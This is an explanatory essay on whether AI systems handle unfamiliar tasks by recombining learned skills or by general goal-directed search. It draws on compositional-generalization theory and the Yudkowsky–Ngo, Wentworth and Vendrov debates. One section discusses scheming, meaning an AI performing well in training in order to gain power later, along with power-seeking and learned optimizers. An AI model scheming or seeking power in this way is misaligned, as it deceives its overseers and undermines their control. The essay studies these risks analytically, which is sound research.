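# Can AI systems solve novel tasks by recombining learned skills?

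## Skills, new combinations and goal-directed search

Recombination, also called composition, is the use of several learned skills together in an arrangement that did not appear in training. For example, a program that has separately learned to reverse a string of letters and to drop the first letter of a string recombines these skills when it does both in a row for the first time. No training set can hold every problem a system will meet, so a system needs some way of going beyond its examples to handle unfamiliar problems. One way is to recombine learned skills, and another is to predict the results of possible actions and choose the action with the best result. How far recombination can go without such prediction is disputed, and the answer affects how much danger to expect from highly capable AI.

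Suppose a cook gets an order for smoked haddock pie with a puff pastry lid, which she has never made. From other dishes, she knows how to poach fish in milk, thicken milk into a white sauce, and fold butter into dough. She can use these techniques in sequence, applying each to the result of the last, without having to picture the finished pie. She poaches the fish, thickens the poaching milk, stirs the fish back in, and lays the pastry on top. Alternatively, she can picture the pie and compare ways of making it. She expects that if she lays the pastry over hot filling, the butter will melt and the lid will be soggy, but that if she lets the filling cool first, the lid will be crisp. She prefers a crisp lid, so she waits. The customer can't tell from the pie which way she worked, because a cook with a habit of never putting raw pastry on anything hot would also have waited.

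### The basic terms

A skill is a learned, reusable way of turning a kind of input into a kind of output. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) represents each skill as a function from possible inputs to possible outputs, and each task as a graph. Each node is one use of a skill, and an arrow runs from one node to another when the later step needs the earlier step's output. The paper's running example is building a binary search tree (a branching structure that keeps numbers in order) from the numbers 1, 2 and 3. The only skill involved is insertion, and the step that inserts 2 takes as input the number 2 and the tree produced by the previous step. A task requires recombination when the system already has the skill at every node but the graph as a whole is new.

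An atomic skill is one that a study treats as having no smaller parts. This choice is a convention, since a skill such as insertion into a tree can be split into comparing numbers and moving down branches, and another researcher could reasonably treat those as the atomic skills.

Compositional generalization is success on new arrangements of parts that the system has already learned. A related property is systematicity, which means that the ability to handle one arrangement of parts comes with the ability to handle related ones. *Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard example that a person who understands "brown dog" and "black cat" also understands "brown cat". The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn introduced the term "systematicity" in 1988 while arguing against neural networks as models of thought, and that dispute has never quite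 ended.

In goal-directed search over world states, a system generates possible actions, predicts the states of the world they lead to, scores those states against a goal, and uses the scores to choose an action. The cook did this when she pictured the two pies. Predictions are usually uncertain, so the standard version weights the value of each outcome by its probability. For every action *a*, the system adds up P(*s* | *a*) × U(*s*) over the possible outcomes *s*, where P is the probability of the outcome given the action and U is its value, and it takes the action with the highest total. Chess programs that look many moves ahead do roughly this in a very small world.

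Means-ends reasoning is broader and covers any way of working out which steps would bring about a given end, including an explicit argument that never compares alternatives. One form is backward chaining, in which the system starts from the desired result, works out what would produce it, and repeats this for each earlier step until it reaches something it can do now. The opposite extreme is a heuristic, a rule of limited scope that goes straight from features of the situation to an action, such as the habit about raw pastry.

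General-purpose search is a single search procedure that accepts any goal as input and can call itself on subgoals. *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, illustrates the range of consequences such a procedure would need to forecast. In its example, a player makes a good chess move to win a game, wins the game to win a tournament, uses the prize money to rent a car, and drives to the supermarket for milk. A chess program can forecast only the beginning of this chain.

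A unified consequentialist chooses its actions in every task by their expected effect on one stable set of goals, so U in the notation above stays the same across tasks. "Consequentialist" here refers to how a system chooses its actions, not to the moral theory of that name. The cook would be one if, unlike most people, she made all her decisions, including those about her pastry, friendships and bedtime, by calculating their effect on, say, the restaurant's takings.

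A system can also use both recombination and search. A search procedure may be one of the skills it has learned, and it may use a series of familiar techniques to carry out a plan it found by searching.

### Four kinds of novelty

Problems can be unfamiliar in different ways, and a system that handles one may fail badly at another.

The mildest case is a new combination of known parts. The cook has poached fish in milk and made white sauce from fresh milk, but the pie needs a sauce made from the poaching milk. Although the number of steps is ordinary, her sauce technique has to work for the first time with milk that is already warm and salty. The output of one skill has to become a usable input for another, a difficulty that He et al. call skill switching.

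Longer chains bring a separate difficulty. Suppose the cook has never folded dough more than three times and this pastry needs six folds. She knows how to fold, but each fold works on the result of the one before, so a tear at fold two is still there at fold six. If every step has an independent 95% chance of going right and nothing repairs a mistake, a chain of five steps succeeds about 77% of the time and a chain of thirty about 21%. Hupkes and colleagues call the ability to handle sequences longer than those in training "productivity". But "longer" can mean folding a bigger sheet of dough or folding the same sheet more times. These are different challenges, and an experiment that varies both together can't separate them.

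A task can also be new in its structure, with steps that branch and merge. In making a pie, for example, the filling and the lid are prepared separately and combined at the end, each at the right temperature. Such tasks are awkward for a language model because it writes its working as a single line of text. It works through one branch and then another, and to merge them it needs a result from far back in the text, whereas in a plain chain of steps the latest result is usually enough.

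Finally, a task may need a skill the system never learned. If the haddock arrives whole and the cook has never filleted a fish, she cannot produce a raw fillet by poaching, thickening and folding in any order. She might still make the dish by poaching the fish whole and picking the flesh off the bones, in which case the task only needed a new combination of skills she already had. It is hard to tell in advance whether a task needs a missing skill or an unusual combination of known ones, and the same doubt applies to any claim that an AI system has invented a method.

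### How language models get their skills

A task is always new relative to a system's training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes how general-purpose AI is made in stages, starting with a very large initial training run, followed by post-training that refines the result.

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing and code. The training algorithm adjusts the strengths of the network's connections to reduce prediction errors. The model picks up whatever skills help it predict text, without being given a list of skills to learn. This is one reason outsiders can rarely say for certain that a particular combination of skills was absent from its training.

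Reinforcement learning (RL) usually comes afterwards. The model attempts tasks, and training makes behaviour more likely if it earns a reward, for instance for a correct final answer. In rejection fine-tuning, a simpler related method, developers collect a model's attempts, discard the wrong ones, and train the model to imitate the rest.

A chain of thought is the intermediate steps that a language model writes before its answer. Later steps can build on earlier ones. Many deployed systems also have a harness, the program around the model that supplies its prompts, tools and memory and handles calls to other models.

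Researchers often report results as pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. In a worked example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), each attempt at a problem has a one in four chance of being right, so pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@10 is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 0.94. The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent draws for the same prompt, which *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) singles out as critical to the measure. Roughly, pass@1 shows what a model does reliably, while pass@k with a large *k* also includes problems it solves only occasionally.

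### Three claims about goals

The claim that an AI system "has goals" can mean any of three things, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

People who call a system goal-directed may mean only that it behaves as if it pursued a goal. The essay *Two Tales of AI Takeover* illustrates this with a rat that has learned to take three steps and press a lever when a note sounds. If the rat starts six steps away and walks all six before pressing, "the rat is heading for the lever" predicts its behaviour better than "the rat takes three steps and lowers a paw". This is a weak claim, since it concerns only which description predicts better. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, imagine a mouse in a maze with no cheese. No route is better than any other for getting cheese, so aimless wandering looks the same as perfect pursuit. Even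 if a mouse does reach some cheese, its goal might have been that piece, any piece, or just an end to hunger. They conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective quantity, but only a measure of how well a formal model fits the system.

A stronger claim is that the system searches internally. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an "optimizer" only if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. The claim is therefore about the system's algorithm, which behaviour alone may not reveal. The definition also covers more than search over world states, since a program that searches through candidate proofs would satisfy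 it without predicting anything about the world.

Changing the environment can help show whether a system is searching for ways to reach a goal or repeating learned behavior. Arbital points out that natural selection built bodies as though it were planning for future offspring, yet it did not immediately adjust when humans began using birth control. A program that learned the video game Pong may likewise be repeating moves that used to win, without predicting where the ball will go. Recombination makes this test less conclusive, because a system with many skills and some ability to recombine them could adapt to many changes without predicting anything. Flexibility alone is therefore weaker evidence of search than it first appears.

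Goal-directed search does not establish the strongest claim, that the system is a unified consequentialist with one goal across all tasks. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* describes an assistant that responds to one prompt by setting reminders and arranging a schedule so that its user reaches a meeting next Thursday, and to another by investigating a research question. The assistant may plan well both times, but each goal came from the prompt, and the two tasks need not serve any further goal. An observer can always construct a utility function that fits what the assistant did, but this does not show that the assistant computes with that function.

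Joe Carlsmith, in *“Clean” vs. “messy” goal-directedness*, contrasts two accounts of how a mind holds and pursues goals. In the clean account, one part of the mind stores the goal and a separate part pursues whatever goal is stored. In the messy account, goal-directed behaviour emerges from many local heuristics, impulses and desires, with no sharp line between goals and abilities. He places humans somewhere in the middle. Hubinger and colleagues assume that internal search is enough to expect a system to have coherent objectives, but they acknowledge that it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient for this.

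This matters because some arguments that advanced AI would turn against its makers assume that an AI competent on unfamiliar problems will also reason generally about consequences. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, uses "scheming" to mean that an AI performs well in training in order to gain power later. He puts the chance at about 25% for a somewhat better than human-level model that was produced by standard training methods, is coherently goal-directed and understands its own situation. The estimate assumes goal-directedness, which a schemer needs in order to reason from a distant aim back to good behaviour today. *The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a reason to expect AI to be goal-directed, arguing that solving problems over long horizons is "essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behavior". If that is right, each gain in ability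 on long, unfamiliar tasks also brings AI closer to being able to scheme. But if recombining learned skills explains much of that ability, a separate argument is needed to show that an AI that can solve new problems will pursue one goal everywhere. Even then, such systems would not necessarily be safe, because, as Carlsmith notes, messy goal-directedness is compatible with seeking power, as it is in humans.

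## The argument that unfamiliar problems require general goal-directed reasoning

Some AI safety researchers doubt that an AI can solve hard, unfamiliar problems just by recombining learned skills. They expect any AI that solves such problems to have learned a more general ability to work out how to achieve almost any goal. Their argument has four steps.

1. Hard, novel tasks are too varied for a system to hold a stored response to each one.
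2. A single compact procedure that searches for whatever achieves a given goal can cover them all.
3. Training favours compact, general procedures over large collections of special-purpose ones.
4. So systems that training has made good at hard, novel tasks will contain a procedure of this kind.

Even if all four are right, it takes a further argument to show that such a system would serve a single set of goals.

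The claim about stored responses is more plausible if the responses are memorised answers than if they are skills. A library of 100 skills allows ten billion chains of five, so a modest library could cover far more tasks than any training set, provided the system can pick the right chain. Such a library is also fairly compact. Defenders of the argument therefore need to show either that recombined skills would still be inadequate for hard tasks, or that training would produce general search anyway.

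### Deep and shallow patterns

In September 2021, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky debated these questions over text chat with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who was more hopeful about keeping advanced AI safe. Ngo suggested that AI trained mainly to make predictions could come to understand the world better than humans do while being much less "agentic". By "agentic", he roughly meant having large-scale motivations and being able to pursue them over long periods.

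Yudkowsky replied that people who expect this underestimate how much different abilities have in common. A system trained to drive red cars very well can also drive blue ones, because the two tasks need nearly the same skill. He thought that proving theorems, doing science and manipulating people also share more than they appear to. Evolution selected human brains for making better handaxes and scheming more cleverly, and those brains could also build nuclear power plants, which evolution had never selected for. Ngo answered that people who don't know how two abilities work may also make the opposite mistake and group them together just because humans have both.

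In this debate, "deep" patterns are ways of solving problems, including reasoning about how to reach a goal, that work across many tasks because they capture what those tasks share. "Shallow" patterns are memorised regularities that work close to the examples they came from. Neither man defined the terms exactly. Yudkowsky described GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known language model, as a huge number of shallow patterns interacting. He expected stronger systems to be different, because a hard problem contains many subproblems, and a few overlapping patterns that solve them all are easier to find than a separate solution for each. He also argued that reality is so complicated that even a simple goal can require complicated behaviour, so a rulebook that achieved the goal without any searching would need an unmanageable number of "if you observe this, do that" entries.

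Yudkowsky asked readers not to present any of these replies as his main idea, since he had picked them to answer Ngo's particular doubts. He also insisted that he was describing what happens by default. He did not rule out building a capable system that lacked deep patterns, but he thought the first methods to work were unlikely to produce one.

Even Yudkowsky thought it plausible, though not certain, that a "shallow mind" could prove one theorem slightly beyond human reach, such as the ABC conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. The system would practise against itself, memorise a vast stock of shallow proof patterns, and search very deeply, without ever understanding mathematics as abstractly as humans do. Brumfiel's *The math community reacts to an AI-generated solution* (2026) reports that AI has since proved a century-old hypothesis, but the proof alone does not settle how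 shallow the system was.

The shallow mind would still need search. Human mathematicians prove smaller theorems on the way to larger ones, and Yudkowsky thought that a system without this goal-directed habit would need an outer framework to direct its search. His model was AlphaZero, a program for chess, Go and shogi in which a neural network suggests promising moves and a tree search written by programmers explores them. He thought such a framework might be enough for superhuman theorem-proving, even if the system could not reflect on itself. This is a substantial concession, because it means learned patterns and a narrow search supplied by humans could produce extraordinary results. But he did not extend it to science in general. A scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world and choose experiments for the differences they will reveal, which involves planning around cause and effect.

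Ngo doubted that this kind of planning is all or nothing. He thought an AI could have "a little bit of" the ability to reason about its causal impact on the world, or a lot of it, and that the training data may determine how much. For example, an agent trained on experiments lasting hours or days might be excellent at those but lose track of what it was doing after a week or a month, because it never had to learn long-term memory. Yudkowsky replied that the underlying machinery matters more than the amount. As an analogy, he said that in the sixteenth century, making one mRNA vaccine would have been nearly as hard as making a million. He also pointed to a language model that had trained on passages of roughly 380 tokens (short pieces of text) and could handle passages of about 4,000. Ngo said that a tenfold increase in length didn't surprise him and a hundredfold one would surprise him a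 little. On this point they differed less than their general positions suggest.

Near the end of the discussion, Yudkowsky was asked how designing nanotechnology differs from predicting the shapes of proteins. He mentioned the possibility that shallow patterns could "overlap and recombine into larger cognitive structures". The resulting system would plan well within nanotechnology but never learn enough about the wider world to take humans into account. He ranked this among the more plausible miracles that anyone could name in advance, but he did not expect it. Nate Soares of MIRI, who moderated, also predicted that shallow patterns would stop being enough. He expected a shift to systems whose plans hold together over many steps and keep correcting course toward a target, though he admitted that GPT's success had already surprised him. The two sides were by then mostly reporting different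 expectations, and neither had an argument that should have changed the other's mind much.

### Goal-directed behaviour without a search module

Yudkowsky's position does not depend on finding a distinct search procedure inside the system. When Ngo asked where the goal-directed reasoning happens in a cat, he said it is spread across the cat's brain and history. If a cat fails to catch a mouse, small parts of its brain change. When the cat later uses those parts again, it does no obvious search, but together they produce movements that catch mice because past failures and successes shaped them toward that result. He added that humans search more explicitly, which is part of why humans have spaceships and cats don't.

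Online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's later book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similar argument. *Resources for Chapter 3* describes an AI as "wanting" something if it reliably steers the world toward certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting as circumstances change. *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* points out that a chess program that wins however its opponent moves shows this kind of want-like behaviour.

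This makes the view harder to refute but also compatible with recombination. A system could steer reliably using thousands of heuristics that training had shaped toward the same results. Concluding that a trained system contains a general procedure for pursuing goals requires the more specific claims about search and compactness.

### Wentworth's case for general-purpose search

John Wentworth's *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022) begins with a man whose job had included prototyping an office, finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, moderating online debates and shipping books abroad by Christmas. He did many of these tasks only once but did them decently. Wentworth takes this as evidence that humans have a general ability to find plans. He counts any process as general-purpose search if it takes in goals from a broad range and returns plans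 that achieve them well.

The definition does not require the process to list complete plans and discard the bad ones. Wentworth thinks people rarely plan like that. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store might notice that time is scarce and shops are plentiful, look for a gap in the calendar, and then choose a shop near wherever they will be. If they remember that they are buying frozen food, they move the trip to the end of the day so they can go straight home. Each step rules out many plans without examining any of them in full.

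The essay focuses on retargetability, the ability to take a new goal as input. A route-finding program can find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle or to Sacramento without any change to its code. This helps even if the program only ever has one final destination, because a good way to find a long route is to find shorter ones to places along the way, and each of those is a search with its own goal. A procedure that calls itself on subgoals therefore has to accept different goals. Wentworth argues that this is a reason to expect training to produce a retargetable search rather than one with a single goal built in.

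Searching a large space is hopelessly slow without heuristics, and heuristics tend to be specialised, which seems to make the reasoning less general. Wentworth gives two answers. First, there are general methods for producing heuristics. In problem relaxation, the solver ignores most of a problem's constraints, solves the easier version, and uses that solution as a guide to the full problem. For example, if the solver ignores the walls of a maze, the shortest path is a straight line, so it can first try corridors that reduce the straight-line distance to the exit. Second, many heuristics depend much more on the environment than on the goal, so heuristics learned for one goal remain useful for others. For example, a busy person does well to find a free slot first whether they are planning a holiday, a workout or a meeting.

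Thane Ruthenis, commenting on the essay, added that the world itself pushes agents toward generality. Agents often face situations for which they could not have memorised even a nearly correct response, and if failure is fatal, only those that can work out a response survive. Wentworth called this a very important point that he had missed.

Wentworth's account involves a lot of recombination, since reusable heuristics are effectively skills and the search procedure applies them in new arrangements. Wentworth adds a single controller that takes a goal and directs their use. But his definition of "general-purpose search" is so broad that a system might satisfy it by assembling a plan from familiar skills without comparing alternatives. Oliver Sourbut objected in a comment that it even seems to cover matrix inversion, a fixed calculation that directly gives the best-fitting answer to certain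 problems. One can therefore accept that capable systems contain general-purpose search in Wentworth's sense and still doubt that they predict and score possible futures.

### Does training favour compact procedures?

The argument from compactness comes from Hubinger and colleagues, who asked when training would produce a network that is itself an optimizer (a "mesa-optimizer"). They assume that training is generally biased toward simpler solutions. If good performance needs very complicated behaviour, a short program that works out the behaviour when required may be simpler than a long one that spells it out. For example, a general method of solving mazes takes much less space to write down than turn-by-turn directions through a huge maze. Under strong enough pressure for short descriptions, training on that one maze might therefore produce a program that can solve any maze.

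They give a second argument, about where the work of finding good actions takes place. Training can do the work in advance by tuning the system's responses, or it can build a system that does the work itself when it meets a task. They measure this work in bits, where each bit halves the number of candidate policies still in play. Suppose that training supplies *P* bits in total and that there are *N* kinds of task, each needing completely different behaviour. Building a system that can do *x* bits of its own searching uses up *f*(*x*) of the training bits, and the rest go into tuning, spread evenly over the tasks. The work applied to each task is then

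(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*.

Tuning is divided among the *N* kinds of task, but search is not, because the system can direct all of its searching at whichever task it currently faces. Suppose, using invented numbers, that *P*, the total amount of training, is 1,000 bits and that each bit of search ability takes 10 bits of training. With 5 kinds of task, pure tuning gives 200 bits per task and pure search gives only 100, so training should produce tuned responses. With 50 kinds of task, tuning gives 20 bits per task and search still gives 100, so training should produce search.

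Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and its assumption that every task needs completely different behaviour rules out recombination. If 50 tasks are all arrangements of the same 5 skills, improving one skill helps with every task that uses it, so the number of separate things to learn is closer to 5 than to 50. The system would still need some way to choose the arrangement, which the model doesn't account for. But a wide variety of tasks favours search only to the extent that the tasks have little in common.

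The paper also gives reasons why training might not produce search. Developers typically use far more computation to train a model than to run it once, which favours developing highly tuned heuristics in advance over searching at run time. Any penalty for slow answers has the same effect. Standard training also improves a network in small steps, so it may never reach a search algorithm if a partly formed one doesn't improve performance.

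Ivan Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, raises a direct objection based on how much computation programs need. Gradient descent is the standard algorithm for training neural networks. Vendrov points out that the shortest program for a job can be extremely slow. For example, one of the shortest ways to sort a list is to shuffle it at random until it happens to be in order. Human programmers like short programs because their own time costs more than a computer's, and he suspects that this preference makes people expect search where it will not occur.

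Gradient descent instead works within fixed limits on computation and memory. Vendrov gives the example of a network with at most 50 steps in sequence, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Training finds the settings that perform best within those limits. Computation the network uses to compare candidates isn't available for producing a better direct response, so the best-performing network may well be "a diffuse bundle of heuristics". He says that AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, probably achieves superhuman play without considering many possibilities, whereas AlphaZero considers tens of thousands of positions before a move.

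He allows that a network might have to learn search to solve randomly generated mazes, where there may be no regularities for heuristics to exploit. He also grants that evolution was under more pressure than gradient descent to find compact methods, because the instructions for a brain had to fit in a genome. His argument is also compatible with other goal-directed mechanisms, such as a controller that, like a thermostat, compares the current state with a desired one and acts on the difference.

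*Searching for Search*, a 2022 essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, identifies a further obstacle to learned search in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Information passes through a transformer's layers once for each prediction, which limits how many steps it can perform in sequence. If a search scores candidates at several points, the network has to learn the scoring routine separately for each one. But these limits apply to a single prediction. A model that writes a chain of thought can use the result of one prediction in the next, and it runs the same layers every time. Hubinger and colleagues had already argued that being able to save and recall intermediate results makes learned search more likely. For models that reason at length in text, the objection from limited steps is therefore much weaker than it was in 2022.

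Wentworth replied to Vendrov that listing actions and evaluating their consequences is the brute-force version of search. He argued that better methods spend little effort on complete candidates, and that the techniques that make them efficient work on many kinds of problem. He wrote his essay on general-purpose search partly to develop this reply. In a comment, Vendrov called general methods for generating heuristics a strong argument for learned search and said he now thought learned search substantially more likely. He added that the recursive structure of search helps only in networks that can reuse their own parts, which transformers cannot do within one prediction.

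Vendrov did not accept the compression argument, though. In Wentworth's version, a policy that needs fewer of the network's connections leaves the others free to vary, so more settings of the network produce it and training is more likely to find it. Vendrov thinks common training methods favour networks with small connection strengths, and that this is not the same as favouring short programs. Lucius Bushnaq replied that he had some mathematics hinting that the two may be roughly equivalent, and Vendrov agreed that this would change his view. The claim that training favours compact procedures thus depends on a technical question they left open. Even if training does favour them, that would not show that general search is more compact than a library of skills.

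### What an experimenter should see

If Wentworth is right, a capable network is fairly likely to contain a reusable search module that receives its objective from elsewhere in the network. An experimenter who found where the network represents the objective could replace it with a different one, leave everything else unchanged, and get a competent plan for the new goal. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth proposes making AI safe by retargeting the search in this way. On his view, the network should use the module for subgoals as well as the final goal, together with heuristics that stay the same when the goal changes. He thinks ability could rise suddenly across many tasks when a network first acquires general search, especially if it has already learned many heuristics.

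On Vendrov's original view, the experimenter would usually find many overlapping heuristics that lead from the situation to an action, with few alternatives being evaluated, rather than a search module. Search would appear mainly in environments like random mazes. Following the analysis by Hubinger and colleagues, the experimenter could also vary the training conditions. More varied tasks and more pressure toward short descriptions should make search more common, and penalties for slow computation should make it rarer.

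If Ngo is right, an AI's abilities will depend on its training data, so an agent trained on tasks lasting a few days will become unreliable on much longer ones unless its training taught it to keep track of what it was doing. Yudkowsky suggested checking for shallow patterns by giving the system an example slightly outside its training data and seeing whether it fails. Failure would be evidence of shallow patterns, but success wouldn't settle whether the system was reasoning generally or recombining learned skills.

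Evidence from inside the network is also hard to interpret. A common tool is the probe, a small program trained to read a feature from the network's internal activity. Researchers have used probes on AlphaZero to detect concepts such as king safety, but *Searching for Search* points out that the probe may be detecting the number of pieces on the board, which tends to correlate with king safety. Even if a probe is right, the network may not use the feature to choose its move. Failing to find search is also inconclusive, because a network might search over constraints or threats instead of complete moves, and a probe built to find candidate moves would miss this.

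## Mathematical results on when recombination can work

A system can have every skill a task needs and still fail to combine them. Small mistakes can add up over a long chain of steps, and one skill's output can be unlike any input the next skill was trained on. The training examples may not contain enough information to identify the separate parts, and the network may not have enough computation to apply them all. Theorists have studied these problems in simplified settings, where they can prove when recombination must work and when it must fail.

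### Compounding error

Mistakes add up over a long chain, as in the example of the repeated pastry folds. If each of *n* steps independently goes right with probability *p* and any mistake ruins the result, the chain succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proves this, and also proves that the chain's probability of success is at most e^(−εn), where ε = 1 − *p* is the probability that a step fails. If each step has a 1 in 100 chance of failing, a chain of 100 steps has at most a 37% chance of succeeding.

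| Reliability of each step | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 90% | 61% |
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.5% |
| 0.9, with checking | 90% | 58% |

The last row assumes that a checker catches nine in ten mistakes and never rejects correct work, and that the system repeats each step until it passes. The chance that a step ends with a wrong result then falls from 10% to about 1.1%, and the chance of success over 50 steps rises from almost zero to more than half.

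Real errors are often not independent. In general, a chain's chance of success is the product of each step's chance of success given that all the earlier steps were right, as *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025) sets out. This product can be much higher than *p*ⁿ. For example, if a model gets every step right on 90% of problems and every step wrong on the rest, each step is 90% reliable, and so is a 50-step chain. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that *p*ⁿ is too pessimistic for transformers because they can look back at what they have written.

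Correction also depends on the kind of error. Taking a majority vote over several attempts removes errors that vary between attempts. It does little about errors caused by gaps in knowledge, which produce the same wrong answer every time. A checker with the same gap would miss these errors too.

A model can also learn to correct its own errors. *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (2025) describes randomly corrupting a model's stored intermediate values during training, so that the model had to detect and fix wrong values before continuing. Li (2026), in *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification*, treats errors as small deviations that each step can enlarge or shrink. Over 50 steps, a deviation that grows by 10% per step becomes about 117 times as large, while one that shrinks by 10% per step almost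 disappears. Li proves that, in one case, training leads a transformer to a solution that shrinks errors, so it stays accurate over arbitrarily long chains.

Compounding error therefore seriously limits uncorrected chains, but correcting them doesn't have to take much foresight. A cook who tastes her sauce and adds salt is responding to how it tastes now, and tasting can be another learned skill.

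### Coverage

A skill may also be less reliable inside a chain than on its own, as when the cook has to make her white sauce with poaching milk instead of fresh. He and colleagues give a bound that accounts for this. If ε is a model's error rate on single-skill training tasks, its chance of failing a whole task is at most *C* × ε. The coverage factor *C* measures how poorly those training tasks match the situations that arise inside whole tasks. Each situation's ratio is its probability, summed over every step of a run without mistakes, divided by its share of the training tasks. *C* is the largest of these ratios.

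For a task of 20 steps, *C* is at least 20, and it equals 20 when each situation is equally common in training and in the task. In that case, if ε is 1%, the chance of failure is at most 20%. But if some situation is ten times as common in the task as in training, *C* is at least 200. The upper bound on the chance of failure is then at least 200%, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 100%. The model might still succeed, but its low error rate on separate skills isn't enough to show that it will.

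Success on branching tasks is harder to guarantee because they contain situations that never occur in single-skill training. When the filling and the lid are both ready to start, the cook faces two possible next steps, a situation that never arises when practicing one skill. Even perfect accuracy on single skills therefore doesn't guarantee any accuracy on the whole task. It is easier to guarantee accuracy on single skills from accuracy on whole tasks. If a mistake at the first step always ruins the result, a model that reliably completes whole tasks must also be reliable at their first steps. He et al. use this to explain why, in their reinforcement learning experiments, practice on whole tasks carried over to single skills better than the reverse.

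A new combination of skills can also have the same effect as one the model has already learned, so it doesn't require anything new. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, trained small transformers on sequences of operations on strings, such as sorting the letters or keeping only the vowels. Some unseen sequences had the same effect as a sequence in training. For many strings, for example, sorting the letters before or after moving each one forward in the alphabet gives the same result. Models that had to answer directly got 70–80% right when every test sequence had such an equivalent in training, and almost none right when no test sequence did. Models that wrote out each intermediate result handled new sequences of a familiar length almost perfectly, but their accuracy fell as operations moved to positions where they had rarely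 appeared in training.

*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park et al., 2025) works out how far a learner can get if it sees only whole problems and their answers. A learner that knows no arithmetic might still notice that swapping 2 + 3 for 1 + 4 never changes the answer to a longer problem. If it has seen (1 + 4) × 7, it can then answer (2 + 3) × 7. A problem is "covered" if a series of such swaps connects it to a training example. The experiments used random lookup tables, so that no other regularity could help. On uncovered problems, a small transformer performed at chance, about 1 in 50, however long it trained. On covered problems, it did better the more training examples supported the necessary swaps.

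Swapping fails when a later step reuses an earlier input. In problems of the form (*a* + *b*) × *a*, replacing 2 + 3 with 1 + 4 changes the answer from 10 to 5, although both sums are 5. The models needed less training data when the steps were written out, but for tasks of this kind they still had to see nearly every combination.

### When the data reveal the parts

A small number of training tasks can cover all the needed skills if the tasks are varied. In *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) consider tasks with *T* steps, each using one of *D* possible operations, which makes *D*ᵀ possible tasks. They prove that a suitable learner can handle the whole family after training on about *D* ln(100*DT*) tasks picked at random. With ten operations and five steps, 86 training tasks are enough for all 100,000 possible ones. Each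 task shows five operations, one per step, so 86 random tasks have a better than 99% chance of including every operation at every step.

The theorem assumes that the learner sees unlimited examples of each training task, and that different operations have detectably different effects on the output. The learner also gets some worked examples of each new task, which let it identify the operations to use. The proof shows that such a learner exists, but not that ordinary training produces one. The researchers also show that a badly chosen training set can fail even if it contains nearly all the tasks.

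*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) gives a related condition for tasks built in layers. If each part has appeared in training together with the parts directly below it, a learner can assemble a full arrangement it has never seen, one layer at a time.

Often, though, the examples show only the finished product, and the learner has to work out the parts. Theorists call the parts "identifiable" if the data are enough to do this. Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues studied the problem in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (2023), using pictures of two simple shapes, one of which could partly hide the other. A model received the position, shape, size and colour of both and had to draw the picture. In training, at least one of the shapes always had a standard form, but in the test both could vary. An ordinary network drew the training pictures well but did worse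 on the test pictures than if it had drawn the average picture every time. A network that drew each shape separately and then laid one over the other explained about 95% of the variation in the test pictures.

They prove that such a model must succeed on new combinations if it meets these main conditions:

- It combines the parts by the same rule as the process that produced the data.
- Every version of every part appears somewhere in training.
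- The examples vary enough to reveal each part completely. If the front shape always hides the same corner of the back one, nobody can learn what that corner looks like.
- The model fits the training data perfectly.

When the researchers left out a range of positions, the errors appeared exactly in that range. When the two shapes were always close together, the share of variation the model explained fell to 59%. One version of the model violated the third condition and still worked, so the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The first condition is the hardest to apply to language models, because they also have to learn the rule for combining parts.

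A model may fail on new combinations even when its input already separates the parts. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, analysed kernel models, which keep a fixed set of features and learn only how much weight to give each one. These models approximate some neural networks. Given a new combination, they can only add up values for the single parts and smaller combinations that appeared in training. That is enough to add two hidden numbers, but not to work out that A matches C from the facts that A matches B and B matches C.

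The model scores a new pair by adding a value for the first item to a value for the second. Suppose A matches C and D matches F, but A doesn't match F and D doesn't match C. The scores for (A, C) and (D, F) have the same total as the scores for (A, F) and (D, C), because both totals contain the same four values. The model therefore can't give both matching pairs high scores and both mismatched pairs low ones.

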